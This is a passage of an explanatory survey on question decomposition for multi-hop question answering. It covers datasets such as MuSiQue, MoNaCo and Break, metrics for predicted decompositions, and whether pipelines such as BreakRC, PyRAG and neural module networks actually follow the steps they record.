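Models might learn such shortcuts because a shortcut can succeed more often than following every step, especially on longer questions. If a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, it gets all *k* steps right with probability *p*ᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier results, with probability *r* however long the question is. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, following the steps succeeds more often than the shortcut for two steps (0.81) but less often for four (0.66). Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted *r*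 to be below *p*ᵏ.

To achieve this, they set two conditions. Let *M* be a strong trained model, *C* the paragraphs, and *q*ᵢ a sub-question with the answer *a*ᵢ:

- If *q*ᵢ depends on an earlier answer *a*ⱼ, then *M* must fail to find *a*ᵢ in *C* when someone hides *a*ⱼ in the sub-question.
- For every *q*ᵢ, *M* must fail to give *a*ᵢ without any paragraphs.

The first condition removes questions like the one about Vonnegut. The second removes facts that the model can recall or guess. For the Namibia question, *M* should be unable to identify an unnamed person's successor, or to name Nujoma or his successor from memory.

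The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four steps. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question comes with its sub-questions, their answers, one supporting paragraph per step and a set of 20 paragraphs that includes hard distractors. For "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", the gold answers are, in order, Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. Researchers can therefore check every intermediate answer and also ask a model each sub-question separately. A larger version adds questions that have no answer because the necessary paragraphs are missing. A model that answers one of these anyway has probably used a shortcut or its memory.

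The filtering keeps a question if a 2021 model fails to find a shortcut, but a stronger model may find one. The second condition has become especially unreliable, as GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% of a filtered MuSiQue sample without any paragraphs. MuSiQue also consists almost entirely of chains of facts, so it can test whether a model found the right bridge entity but barely tests counting or comparing.

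Researchers still use MuSiQue's steps, though not always as explanations. *Compositional Self-Improvement* has a model answer the sub-questions in order, then trains it to give the resulting final answer directly. If the model answers "King George III" when asked who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763, and "1820" when asked when he died, then 1820 becomes the training label for the combined question. The trained model doesn't have to write out the steps and may no longer use them.

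### Steps that produce the answer

Tomer Wolfson, first author of the Break paper, used QDMR again in *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that contains both operations and intermediate answers. Its 1,315 questions would each take a person a long time to answer. One is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader, which takes 719 Wikipedia pages to answer.

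The order of work was nearly the reverse of R3's. Workers wrote questions that would interest a given kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, without seeing any answers or evidence. Four experienced workers then wrote the decompositions. A program turned each step into questions for other workers, who answered them from Wikipedia and recorded the supporting sentence, table or list. The program computed everything else, including the final answer.

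For example, if the first step returns a list of kings, the program generates a separate second question for each king. In the example about authors and papers, one question per author would keep each list of papers linked to its author. A MoNaCo decomposition has about five steps on average, which expand into an average of 66.5 intermediate questions. The whole dataset has 90,773 intermediate questions.

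Wolfson and colleagues extended QDMR to 31 operators and wrote a Python function for each so that the steps could be run. They split Break's single arithmetic operator into separate functions for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and percentages. Each function has specified input and output types. Count, for instance, takes a list of text items and returns a whole number.

Since the final answer is the output of the steps, nobody had to invent steps to fit it. But a faulty decomposition can produce a wrong gold answer that matches it perfectly. To guard against this, the researchers read every decomposition, corrected 14% of them, and validated the final answers by hand.

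MoNaCo allows a more thorough check of intermediate answers than the other datasets, but its gold answers can be incomplete or out of date. For questions that ask for a list, two workers' lists had to overlap by more than 77%, and only the shared items became the gold answer, so a model would lose marks for a correct item that one worker missed. Wolfson and colleagues expected 16.1% of the final answers to change every year and another 34.1% every few years, so they published the date of each answer.

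"MoNaCo" does not use its intermediate answers to check the reasoning that models wrote. The best model it tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 score of 61.2% on final answers, but that result is more than a year old and later models may have done better. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered the intermediate list questions on their own. It found 61.1% of the items when the gold list had two to five, but only 27.6% when the list had 101 to 500. This test shows which steps were hard for the model, but not whether it used such steps when it answered a whole question.

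A 2026 study put the typed notation to wider use. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, wrote decompositions for 1,433 questions from six datasets in MoNaCo's syntax. Each line names a variable, declares its type and contains a sub-question. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the program is roughly:

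1. answer_1, a list of text items: the founding members of the European Union
2. answer_2, a list of text items: the capital city of each item in answer_1
3. answer_3, one text item: the northernmost city in answer_2

Type checking catches some errors automatically, such as a single name where the next step needs a list. But the program doesn't contain the intermediate answers, so checking those still requires a source that supplies them, such as MuSiQue. Types also don't guarantee a valid decomposition. Madhwal and colleagues checked every program by hand, but the last line of this one, if executed literally, returns Berlin when the question asks for a country. The program passes the type check because "Berlin" and "Germany" are both text items.

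## What do scores for predicted decompositions measure?

Annotators decomposed the questions in Break, but a question-answering system also has to handle new questions. In the Break paper, Wolfson and colleagues therefore set a prediction task, in which a program called a parser reads a question and writes its QDMR. They treat this as a kind of translation from the question into a single string that lists the steps in order, with a marker between them. The parser is given no passage, image or database, and it doesn't answer the question.

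### Four ways to compare two lists of steps

Wolfson and colleagues score a parser by comparing its steps with the gold steps, using four metrics:

- *Exact match* is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise.
- *SARI* comes from research on text simplification. It compares the parser's changes to the question with the annotator's, by looking at which sequences of up to four words each of them added, kept and deleted. It averages the F1 scores for added and kept sequences and the precision for deleted ones.
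- *Graph edit distance* (GED) is the cost of the cheapest series of edits that turns one step graph into the other. Adding or deleting a node or an arrow costs 1. Replacing node *u* with node *v* costs 1 − Align(*u*, *v*), where Align is the proportion of words that match between the two steps. The total is divided by the size of the larger graph, and lower is better.
- *GED+* also allows edits that merge several steps into one or split one into several. The search for the cheapest series can take very long, so Wolfson and colleagues computed GED+ only for graphs with up to five nodes.

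Their own example shows how a valid decomposition can lose points. The request is "Show me all the flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline on Thursday", and there are two decompositions:

| Step | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flights | flights from Atlanta to Baltimore |
| 2 | #1 from Atlanta | #1 on any airline |
| 3 | #2 to Baltimore | #2 on Thursday |
| 4 | #3 on Thursday | |
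| 5 | #4 from any airline | |

Both are valid, since they lead to the same flights. If the longer version is the gold one and a parser predicts the shorter one, exact match is 0. For GED, the gold graph is a chain of five nodes and four arrows, and the predicted graph has three nodes and two arrows. The edits must remove at least two nodes and two arrows, so the edit cost is at least 4. Differences in wording add to this, because the Thursday and airline steps come in opposite orders, and no pairing of nodes that keeps the two remaining arrows in place can match both.

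The paper does not specify whether the size of a graph includes its arrows. The distance is at least 4/5 (0.8) if only nodes count, and at least 4/9 (0.44) if arrows count too. Counting arrows fits the published results better. A baseline that returns the whole question as a single step has an average GED of 0.937 on standard QDMR, and most of its scores would be above 1 if only nodes counted.

Even 0.44 is a poor score. The best parser in the paper averaged a better 0.322 on standard test questions, and people still judged nearly half of its predictions wrong. GED+ should give the shorter version a better score, since one edit can merge the first three gold steps, but the paper does not give the penalty for a merge.

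### How good was the 2020 parser?

That parser was CopyNet, a neural network that writes the steps one word at a time and can copy words from the question. Its results are now history, but they show how much depends on the metric. These are the scores on the development set:

| Metric | Questions | Question unchanged | Hand-written rules | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | standard | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.154 |
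| Exact match | high-level | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| SARI | standard | 0.431 | 0.508 | 0.748 |
| SARI | high-level | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.722 |
| GED (lower is better) | standard | 0.937 | 0.799 | 0.318 |
| GED (lower is better) | high-level | 0.793 | 0.659 | 0.319 |

On the test set, CopyNet's exact match was 0.157 for standard and 0.083 for high-level decompositions. CopyNet looks much better under SARI, but a program that does not decompose high-level questions at all still scores 0.501, because most words in a decomposition come from the question and SARI gives credit for keeping them.

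Wolfson and colleagues also read 100 of CopyNet's predictions, 50 standard and 50 high-level, and judged 54% of each kind correct. Among the standard predictions, 24% matched the gold steps exactly and another 30% were equivalent to them. Among the high-level predictions, 8% matched exactly and another 46% were equivalent. One equivalent prediction used subtraction for the question about cylinders.

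Some small errors in wording changed the meaning substantially. For "Where is the youngest teacher from?", CopyNet's last step was "where is #1", without "from", which changes the question to one about the teacher's present location. Any metric that counts shared words would penalise this error only lightly, and would take off more for the shorter flight decomposition, even though that one is correct.

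### Giving credit for equivalent steps

Hasson and Berant proposed LF-EM, a metric that compares logical forms instead of text. A program first identifies the operator in each step. It then drops function words and words the operator already expresses, and replaces synonyms with a single word. It merges chains of filter steps, and combines a filter or project step with the select step before it, so "objects" followed by "#1 that are metal" becomes equal to "metal objects". Finally, it puts the steps in a standard order and checks whether the two forms match exactly.

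Under these rules, both flight decompositions should reduce to one step with the same words and count as a match. A prediction that returns the whole request as a single step should also match. For questions like this one, LF-EM therefore measures whether the parser kept all the conditions, but not whether it separated them.

The choice of metric more than doubled CopyNet's score on the standard test set. It scored 0.157 on exact match, 0.294 on the leaderboard's official metric, which normalizes the text before comparing it, and 0.388 on LF-EM. Hasson and Berant checked the last two metrics on 50 predictions from a later parser. LF-EM marked 52% of the predictions as correct and the official metric marked 40%, and neither marked a wrong decomposition as correct. Both therefore give a lower limit on how many predictions are correct.

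Later parsers used pretrained language models. CopyNet with BERT had an LF-EM of 0.47 on the test set, and the top leaderboard entry in 2021, which used BART, had 0.496. Hasson and Berant also built a parser that predicts the whole step graph at once. It scored 0.44 and was 16 times faster than CopyNet with BERT.

Those two parsers have similar LF-EM scores, but Hasson and Berant found a bigger difference when they read 30 supposed errors from each. They judged 70% of the errors from CopyNet with BERT to be correct decompositions, compared with 40% for the graph parser. If the samples are representative, about 84% of the first parser's predictions were correct and about 66% of the second's. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but the parsers may differ much more in validity than the three-point gap in LF-EM suggests.

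In a few cases the gold steps were wrong. For a question about how many objects are either yellow or shiny, the annotator added the number of yellow objects to the number of shiny ones, which counts every shiny yellow object twice. The graph parser correctly counted the shiny objects and then added only the yellow ones that were not shiny, but its prediction scored 0.

Human judgment can also be too generous. Another item is true if an image has exactly two fluffy dogs and no reflections. The gold steps check for any reflection, but one parser's steps check only for reflections of the dogs. Hasson and Berant counted these as equivalent, although the two decompositions would give different answers for a picture of two fluffy dogs beside a reflected tree.

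A parser partly learns how annotators decomposed a particular kind of question. When Hasson and Berant left the NLVR2 items, which are about photographs, out of the training data, the LF-EM of CopyNet with BERT on those items fell from 0.344 to 0.039. Leaving out the GeoQuery items lowered LF-EM on them only from 0.66 to 0.52.

### Language models on Break

Large language models can attempt the task from a few examples in the prompt, without training on Break. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) tested several early models on 1,000 development questions. GPT-3 had an LF-EM of 0.042 with randomly chosen examples and 0.253 when a trained retrieval system chose helpful ones. The score for Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, rose from 0.089 to 0.295.

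Much of this success came from imitating examples in the prompt. When Rubin and colleagues tested a smaller model, GPT-Neo, 41.1% of its decompositions had the same structure as one of these examples. Of those, 58.0% matched the gold steps, compared with 14.5% of the rest.

*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with longer prompts. With 128 examples, the best LF-EM was 0.384 for Llama3-70B and 0.391 for Qwen2.5-72B. With 1,024 examples, Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.422. Both models date from 2024, so these scores don't measure what current models can do.

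These models' lower scores don't show that they understand questions less well than BART, a far smaller network that scored 0.496 four years earlier. A parser trained on Break can learn the annotators' habits from about 44,000 examples, while a prompted model has to infer them from at most 1,024. LF-EM also rejects many valid decompositions, so a model can score badly if it decomposes questions sensibly but differently from the annotators. Nobody seems to have checked by hand how many of the newer models' rejected decompositions were valid.

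### Do closer matches lead to better answers?

Large differences in decomposition quality affect answers when a system carries out the steps. Wolfson and colleagues ran one such system on 2,765 HotpotQA questions. Its F1 score for answers was 44.6 with gold steps, 37.7 with CopyNet's steps and 26.5 with steps from hand-written rules.

Departures from the gold steps aren't necessarily harmful, and one result seems to show that an extra step helps. *From Query to Logic* (Bian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called ORACLE with GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The model first lists the entities, categories and relations in a question, which the paper calls an ontology. It then writes a logical formula, turns it into sub-questions, and answers them one by one using paragraphs from the dataset.

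Bian and colleagues compared the number of sub-questions with a reference number for 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA:

| Sub-questions compared with reference | Share of questions | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer | 12.4% | 0.408 |
| Same number | 46.4% | 0.479 |
| One more | 39.2% | 0.686 |

They conclude that a redundant step does much less harm than a missing one and often helps. But the extra step may not be redundant. The reference number comes from the dataset's evidence triples, which record facts but not comparisons. One of the paper's examples asks which of two films had the director who died first. The evidence has four triples, which give each film's director and each director's date of death. ORACLE produced five sub-questions, the last of which compares the dates. The question can't be answered without that comparison, so the reference number is one too low.

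The type of question may also explain the higher F1. A question that compares two films names both possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time. A question that requires a chain of facts has an answer, such as a name or date, that the system must find outside the question. If most questions in the "one more" group are comparisons, that group would score higher even if the number of steps had no effect. ORACLE's F1 on the dataset's "compositional" questions, which are chains, was 0.476, almost the same as in the "same number" group. Bian and colleagues did not compare step counts within each type of question, which would have separated the two explanations. They also did not test whether adding or removing a step for the same question changed the answer.

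Some researchers measure only whether predicted decompositions improve answers, without comparing them with gold steps. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* trained Llama3-8B on Break to predict sequences of operators, then used these to choose and order the examples in prompts. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks was 72.4%, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier method. This shows that predicted operators can be useful for finding similar questions, even though the model that answers the questions never has to carry them out.

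### Where the answering model comes in

Exact match, SARI, GED, GED+ and LF-EM all compare the predicted steps with the gold steps and use no other input. Replacing the answering model with a different model, or with a program that guesses, would therefore not change the scores.

A parser can therefore get an exact match of 1 even if the answering model ignores the predicted steps and reaches the right answer by a shortcut. Conversely, if a database system carries out the shorter flight decomposition, those three steps accurately describe how it found the flights, even though their exact match is 0.

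The "Reasoning F1" used by Bian and colleagues does include some of the answering model's output. It measures how many words the sub-questions and their answers share with the gold evidence. ORACLE's answers were better when this overlap was above 0.5. For a competing method, LPKG, answers to some types of question were worse when overlap was high. On "inference" questions, such as those about grandfathers, LPKG's answer F1 was 0.615 with low overlap and 0.231 with high overlap. Bian and colleagues infer that ORACLE is more faithful to its steps and that LPKG often does not follow its plan.

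The overlap can't establish either claim. An easy question may produce both good steps and a good answer, even if the answer doesn't depend on the steps. A plan to look up a grandfather directly would share few words with evidence about two fathers, even if the system followed that plan exactly.

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, use gold decompositions to test the answering model itself. They ask a model the whole question, then ask it the first step, insert its answer into the second step and ask that. The score is the agreement between the two final answers. The steps for HotpotQA and DROP came from Break, and the other two datasets included their own. Across twelve models, average agreement correlated with accuracy on all four datasets, with coefficients from 0.86 to 0.94. From a new model's agreement alone, they could predict its accuracy to within three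 percentage points on average.

This correlation helps spot likely mistakes, but some of it is unsurprising, since two correct answers always agree. Agreement also doesn't show that the model used the steps to answer the whole question. It could take a shortcut on that question and still answer both steps correctly when asked for them.

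## Is a system that answers step by step explained by its steps?

When a model answers a whole question at once, it is hard to tell whether it used any particular steps. One remedy is to have a program send the model one step at a time, never the whole question, and build the answer from the results. Wolfson and colleagues built such a program, BreakRC, to show how Break's decompositions could be used. They also built a system that uses the same steps only to search for text. It was clearly more accurate than BreakRC, but its steps explain less of its answer.

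### How BreakRC carries out the steps

BreakRC works through a high-level QDMR in order. It has a search engine, which finds Wikipedia paragraphs by matching words, and a reading model, which takes a question and those paragraphs and returns possible answers with probabilities. What happens next depends on the operator:

- *Select*: BreakRC searches for the text of the step and has the reading model answer it.
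- *Project*: BreakRC replaces the reference, such as #1, with the answer it already has, then searches and reads as before.
- *Filter*: BreakRC turns the condition into a separate question, answers it, and intersects the result with the earlier one. It multiplies each candidate's two probabilities and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.
- *Comparison*: Ordinary code compares the values from earlier steps, without the reading model.

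Suppose the first step gives two actors probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the condition alone gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The filter multiplies each actor's two probabilities to get 0.12 and 0.32, then rescales these to 0.27 and 0.73, so the second actor is now more likely.

One HotpotQA question concerns a sitcom in which the actor of Professor Sprout in *Harry Potter* played a mother, and asks for the daughter's name. Wolfson and colleagues give the gold steps but not BreakRC's intermediate answers, so the last column here shows the correct ones:

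| Gold step | What BreakRC should look up | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. actor of Professor Sprout in *Harry Potter* | the same words | Miriam Margolyes |
| 2. sitcom that #1 acted as a mother in | sitcom that Miriam Margolyes acted as a mother in | *Frannie's Turn* |
| 3. daughter name in #2 | daughter name in *Frannie's Turn* | Olivia |

The original question doesn't mention Margolyes or *Frannie's Turn*, so a single search using its wording will probably miss the article about the sitcom. The later steps can find that article because they include the earlier results.

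### The more accurate system skips the steps

Wolfson and colleagues tested BreakRC on 2,765 HotpotQA questions, with all of Wikipedia to search. The baseline, BERTQA, searches once with the whole question and reads as many paragraphs as BreakRC does. BERTQA's reading model had an advantage because it was trained on HotpotQA, while BreakRC's was trained only on single-step questions from another dataset, SQuAD.

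The second system, called the combined model, runs BreakRC but discards its answers. It keeps the ten highest-ranked paragraphs that BreakRC found and gives them to BERTQA with the original question.

| System | Answer F1 | Found both necessary paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTQA | 43.3 | 46.3% |
| BreakRC, gold steps | 44.6 | 59.2% |
| BreakRC, predicted steps | 37.7 | 52.5% |
| Combined, gold steps | 52.4 | 59.2% |
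| Combined, predicted steps | 49.3 | 52.5% |
| Combined, steps from hand-written rules | 42.6 | 40.3% |
| One search per noun phrase, then BERTQA | 41.2 | 40.8% |

These are 2020 models, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. The last two rows show that the combined model improved because its searches followed a good decomposition, not just because it searched more often. Searching for every noun phrase in the question did worse than the baseline, and so did using steps from simple rules.

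In the combined model, though, the steps explain only the search. If it answers "Olivia", the steps explain why the article on *Frannie's Turn* was among its paragraphs, but not how BERTQA got from the original question and ten paragraphs to that name. BERTQA might have followed the chain from actor to sitcom to daughter, or picked the only daughter mentioned in the paragraphs.

The experiment doesn't establish that following the steps lowers accuracy. BreakRC can't carry out the yes-or-no steps that 9.4% of the questions contain. If it scored zero on those questions, getting 83% of them right would be enough to give the combined model its whole 7.8-point lead. The combined model's training on HotpotQA probably helped too. On the 48% of questions with a project step, BreakRC with gold steps scored 41.9, compared with 31.0 for BERTQA. Wolfson and colleagues do not report the combined model's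 score on these questions.

Results from newer models give more reason to doubt that retrieved paragraphs explain an answer. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three current models HotpotQA questions with all the evidence, then deleted the evidence for one step at a time. On questions the models had first answered correctly, a deletion prevented a correct answer only 16.6% of the time on average. A model may still use a paragraph it does not need, but retrieving a paragraph in a search step is weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

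### The argument for faithfulness by construction

The difference between the two systems is in what the last model call receives. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be the steps of the sitcom question, and let *R* stand for searching and reading. In simplified form, BreakRC computes:

- *a*₁ = *R*(*s*₁)
- *a*₂ = *R*(*s*₂ with *a*₁ filled in)
- final answer = *R*(*s*₃ with *a*₂ filled in)

The combined model computes its final answer as *B*(*q*, *P*), where *B* is BERTQA's reading model, *q* is the original question and *P* is the set of paragraphs. BreakRC never passes *q* to the reading model, so the model can't ignore the steps and answer *q* directly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* calls ignoring the steps in this way "skip-step reasoning".

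*Selection-Inference* (2022) claims that its step-by-step system is faithful by construction. The system alternates between two language model calls. One selects facts from the supplied text, and the other draws a conclusion from those facts without being given the question. The paper argues that the model therefore "cannot ignore reasoning when producing the final answer".

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, extended this design. For example, given a question about what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, their system selects the facts that runways are pathways for airplanes and that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and concludes that more runways would reduce it. Another component then chooses the answer option closest to that conclusion, again without access to the question. Even when Creswell and Shanahan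 gave this component correct reasoning for a set of school science questions, it chose the right answer only 88.8% of the time.

They also define "faithful" more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, requiring each conclusion to follow logically from the selected facts. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the model draws correct conclusions.

Jacovi and Goldberg would still want the claim tested. The earlier test, replacing an intermediate answer, is simple to run on BreakRC. We can change *Frannie's Turn* to another sitcom and check whether step 3 returns a daughter from that one. The design guarantees that step 3 will contain the new title, but not that the reading model will use it.

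### Inside a step

BreakRC records the question and answer for each step, but not how the reading model found the answer. In step 2, the model could ignore "as a mother" and return whichever sitcom appears next to Margolyes's name. If the paragraphs mention only one sitcom, the record looks the same as if the model had checked her role. The record faithfully shows how results passed from step to step, but it is not evidence that the system checked the role.

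Splitting a question into smaller steps leaves less unexplained, but it also gives errors more chances to spread. Modular networks go further by trying to assign each operation to its own part of the network. A third option is to perform the operation with ordinary code, as BreakRC does for comparisons.

In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into formal notation, and a solver does all of the reasoning. The paper calls this reasoning "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a similar system, Faithful CoT, in which a language model writes sub-questions and their dependencies, and a solver such as a Python interpreter runs the resulting program. These systems replace opaque reasoning steps with ones anybody can check, but the translation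 remains opaque, and according to the survey, a syntax error can break the process. A solver also can't read an article to find out who played Professor Sprout, so multi-hop questions about text still need a language model for most steps.

A step may also depend on more than its stated inputs. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, call a step *modular* if its behaviour depends only on its labelled input. They had a language model write its reasoning as a series of function calls, such as one that takes "scored a touchdown" and returns the sport. The model wrote the whole series in a single context, so earlier text could have influenced any call. Most steps passed an automatic test for modularity, but that result comes from a 2024 model on other kinds of task.

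One failure shows why separate calls help. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) tests several existing pipelines on a MuSiQue question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed a band. The performer is Kevin Drew, and the city is Toronto. IRCoT, which keeps its reasoning and all retrieved passages in one long prompt, correctly wrote that the band was based in Toronto but then answered with a bus terminal in Philadelphia. A system like BreakRC would have put "Toronto" into the next question.

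Some recent pipelines separate the steps only partly. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) plans its sub-questions in advance with QDMR-style references such as #1, but gives each new step all the earlier questions and answers as context. When it compares two films, the first release date could therefore influence the lookup of the second, even though the step graph has no arrow between the two steps.

### When the original question comes back

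Withholding the original question doesn't help if a sub-question contains most of it. Malon and Bai (2020), in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, noticed this while training a system to write the second question of a two-step chain. The system could copy the original question and the first paragraph as its follow-up. The reading model would then do all the reasoning in what looked like a single step. To prevent this, they first trained the reading model on single-step questions and then kept it fixed.

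They then supplied the correct paragraphs. Using the generated follow-ups gave an F1 of 19.0, using the original question unchanged gave 34.9, and using whichever of the two produced an answer gave 43.8. Many questions clearly didn't need the chain, but it helped with some. For example, the model answered 1993 when asked for the birth year of the actress who co-created *The Nanny*, but correctly answered 1957 when the follow-up asked when Fran Drescher was born.

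A sub-question can also contain the answer, for instance by asking whether the daughter in *Frannie's Turn* was called Olivia. Break's restricted vocabulary made this nearly impossible for annotators, but a language model that writes its own sub-questions can use any words and may already know the answer.

*Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PyRAG, which has a rule against such leaks. PyRAG writes a Python program that searches for text, answers sub-questions and stores the results in named variables. To find out whether the director of *Inception* or of *Jurassic Park* was born earlier, the program looks up both directors, inserts their names into two further questions, and stores the birth dates. The program's last line must list these facts and then repeat the original question word for word. The prompt forbids inserting intermediate answers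 into that question.

This keeps the original question intact but reintroduces it at the most important point. The final call gets no documents, so the model can't find a shortcut in them, but it can still answer from memory. BreakRC would compare the two dates with code, whereas PyRAG's prompt requires a language model to give the final answer. Replacing a stored birth date would test whether the model answers from memory, but Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, cost and sources of error instead.

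The PyRAG results suggest that executing steps can improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, average exact match on three multi-hop datasets rose from 21.3% with a single search to 36.3% with PyRAG, and execution accounted for the largest part of the gain. But the program sometimes searches only once for a question that needs several steps. It then runs without an error and leaves an accurate record, though the record doesn't show how that one search led to the answer.

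DeFT-RAG, Kang and Li's own system, writes one self-contained sub-question at a time, answers it from selected passages, and adds the pair to a table. Its final call also receives the original question, together with the table but no passages. The model could plausibly answer that question from memory instead of from the table, since GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models they used, answered 52.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieving anything. The newer Qwen3.6 answered 42.7% correctly.

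*Better Decomposition, Free Aggregation* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Syfer, a multilingual system with no separate final call. As in BreakRC, the answer to the last sub-question is the final answer. However, Syfer checks that this sub-question, with earlier answers filled in, is close in meaning to the original question (a similarity score of at least 0.8). The check helps preserve the original question's conditions, but it also favours a last sub-question that repeats much of the original, which would let the model do most of the reasoning in that step.

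### Plans that change after the results are seen

BreakRC never changes its steps, but many newer pipelines do, because a fixed plan can't recover from a bad start. ComposeRAG (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the retrieved passages support its final answer. If they don't, it reviews the whole record, including the intermediate answers, and decomposes the question again, up to three times. On 200 MuSiQue questions, this raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.5%, as judged by a language model.

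The final steps did run, so they can accurately describe the last attempt, but they omit the failed attempts and the reason the plan changed. A model that has already seen possible answers can also write a plan that leads to one of them, much as R3's annotators could work backwards from the recorded answer. ComposeRAG's prompt instructs the model to use earlier answers only to find flaws in the plan, but the model still reads those answers, so the instruction doesn't prevent it from planning towards one of them.

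*D²F-ReAG* (2026) makes smaller changes. After each answer that it rates as reliable, it rewrites the related sub-questions to include the new information. BreakRC also does this by substitution, but it changes only the reference, while a language model can change anything in the sentence. Kang and Li found that such rewriting sometimes inserts the wrong name or leaves the placeholder in.

Whether a system's steps explain its answer depends partly on when and why it revised them. *Hi-Q* checks and repairs its decomposition using only the original question and the proposed steps, so no retrieved answer can influence the repair. PyRAG rewrites its program when Python reports an error, which happened for about 5% of questions in a HotpotQA sample. An error such as an undefined variable gives the model little reason to favor a particular answer, so revising in response to one is much safer than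 revising a plan because its answer looked wrong.

DeFT-RAG chooses each sub-question after seeing the earlier answers, so it has no advance plan to revise. It also records the sub-questions it could not answer, which keeps the sequence visible. But it can bypass the steps in two ways. If a smaller model judges that the first search found all the evidence, DeFT-RAG answers the original question immediately. If six steps don't produce enough facts, it searches again with the original question and answers from those passages, without using the table. In that case, the system did carry out the six recorded steps, but the final answer doesn't depend on any of them.

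## Do neural modules perform the steps they are named for?

BreakRC's record shows what each step returned, but not how the reading model arrived at it. Neural module networks are an attempt to show how each step is carried out. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, noticed that "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding a dog, so they built a separate network for each question from reusable parts called modules, such as one that recognizes dogs and one that classifies colors.

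In these networks, a parser turns the question into a program, and an executor then connects and runs the modules that the program names. For the question "How many dogs in the photograph are black?", the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])), which runs from the inside out, like R3's programs. Modules such as find and filter are small components trained together to get the final answers right.

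In principle, this is the operational explanation that Thayaparan and colleagues wanted, because the program that explains the answer is the same one the network runs. But when the network is trained only on final answers, nothing requires the `find` module to find all the dogs.

### When find does filter's job

Suppose a photograph shows a black dog, a brown dog and a cat. An object detector first draws boxes around the things in it, and find and filter each give every box a probability of belonging to their output. Two networks could run the same program like this:

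| Module | First network selects | Second network selects |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | black dog, brown dog | black dog |
| filter[black] | black dog | black dog |
| count | 1 | 1 |

Both answers are right, so training on answers does not favor the first network. But anyone who read the second network's program would think the network had found the brown dog and then rejected it.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) reports a trained network with this kind of fault. The network had to judge whether "All the dogs are black" was true of an image with two dogs, one of them not black. The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the numbers are equal. The network correctly answered False, but its find module had missed one of the dogs. The paper describes this as two steps collapsing into one module.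 The collapse can't have been complete, because if find had returned exactly the black dogs in both halves of the program, the counts would have matched and the answer would have been True.

### Two measures of module-wise faithfulness

Subramanian and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the Break paper, investigated how common such faults are. They tested one network on NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and another on DROP. For NLVR2, they converted Break's decompositions automatically into 26,311 programs for training and 5,772 for development. The image network had no parser and always received these gold programs.

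People then recorded what each module should return. Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 NLVR2 examples, and annotators marked the correct words in the passage for 215 DROP questions. *Module-wise faithfulness* is how well the outputs of a trained network's modules match these annotations. When measuring it, Subramanian and colleagues supplied gold programs for DROP too, so that a parser's mistakes would not lower the modules' scores.

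On images, the measure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if the area it shares with an annotated box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the proportion of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the proportion of annotated boxes that some selected box matches. The best achievable average is 0.89 because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

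On text, a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage. If the annotators marked the spans *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and *P*(*s*ᵢ) is the total probability on the words of span *s*ᵢ, the error is:

*I* = −[log *P*(*s*₁) + … + log *P*(*s*ₙ)]

A lower error is better. In the football report with field goals of 48, 29 and 41 yards, find[field goals] should select all three. If it gives each a third of the probability, the error is 3.3, using natural logarithms. If it gives 98% to the longest and 1% to each of the others, the error is 9.2. The error is above zero even in the first case because the module has to divide its probability among three spans, so the error depends partly on how many items a step should return.

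### Gold programs were not enough

These are the results on NLVR2. LXMERT is a model without modules, and the module networks use it to represent the sentence and the images.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, most flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, count by simple addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, intermediate count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
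| Intermediate count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Intermediate count, supervised outputs | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Intermediate count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

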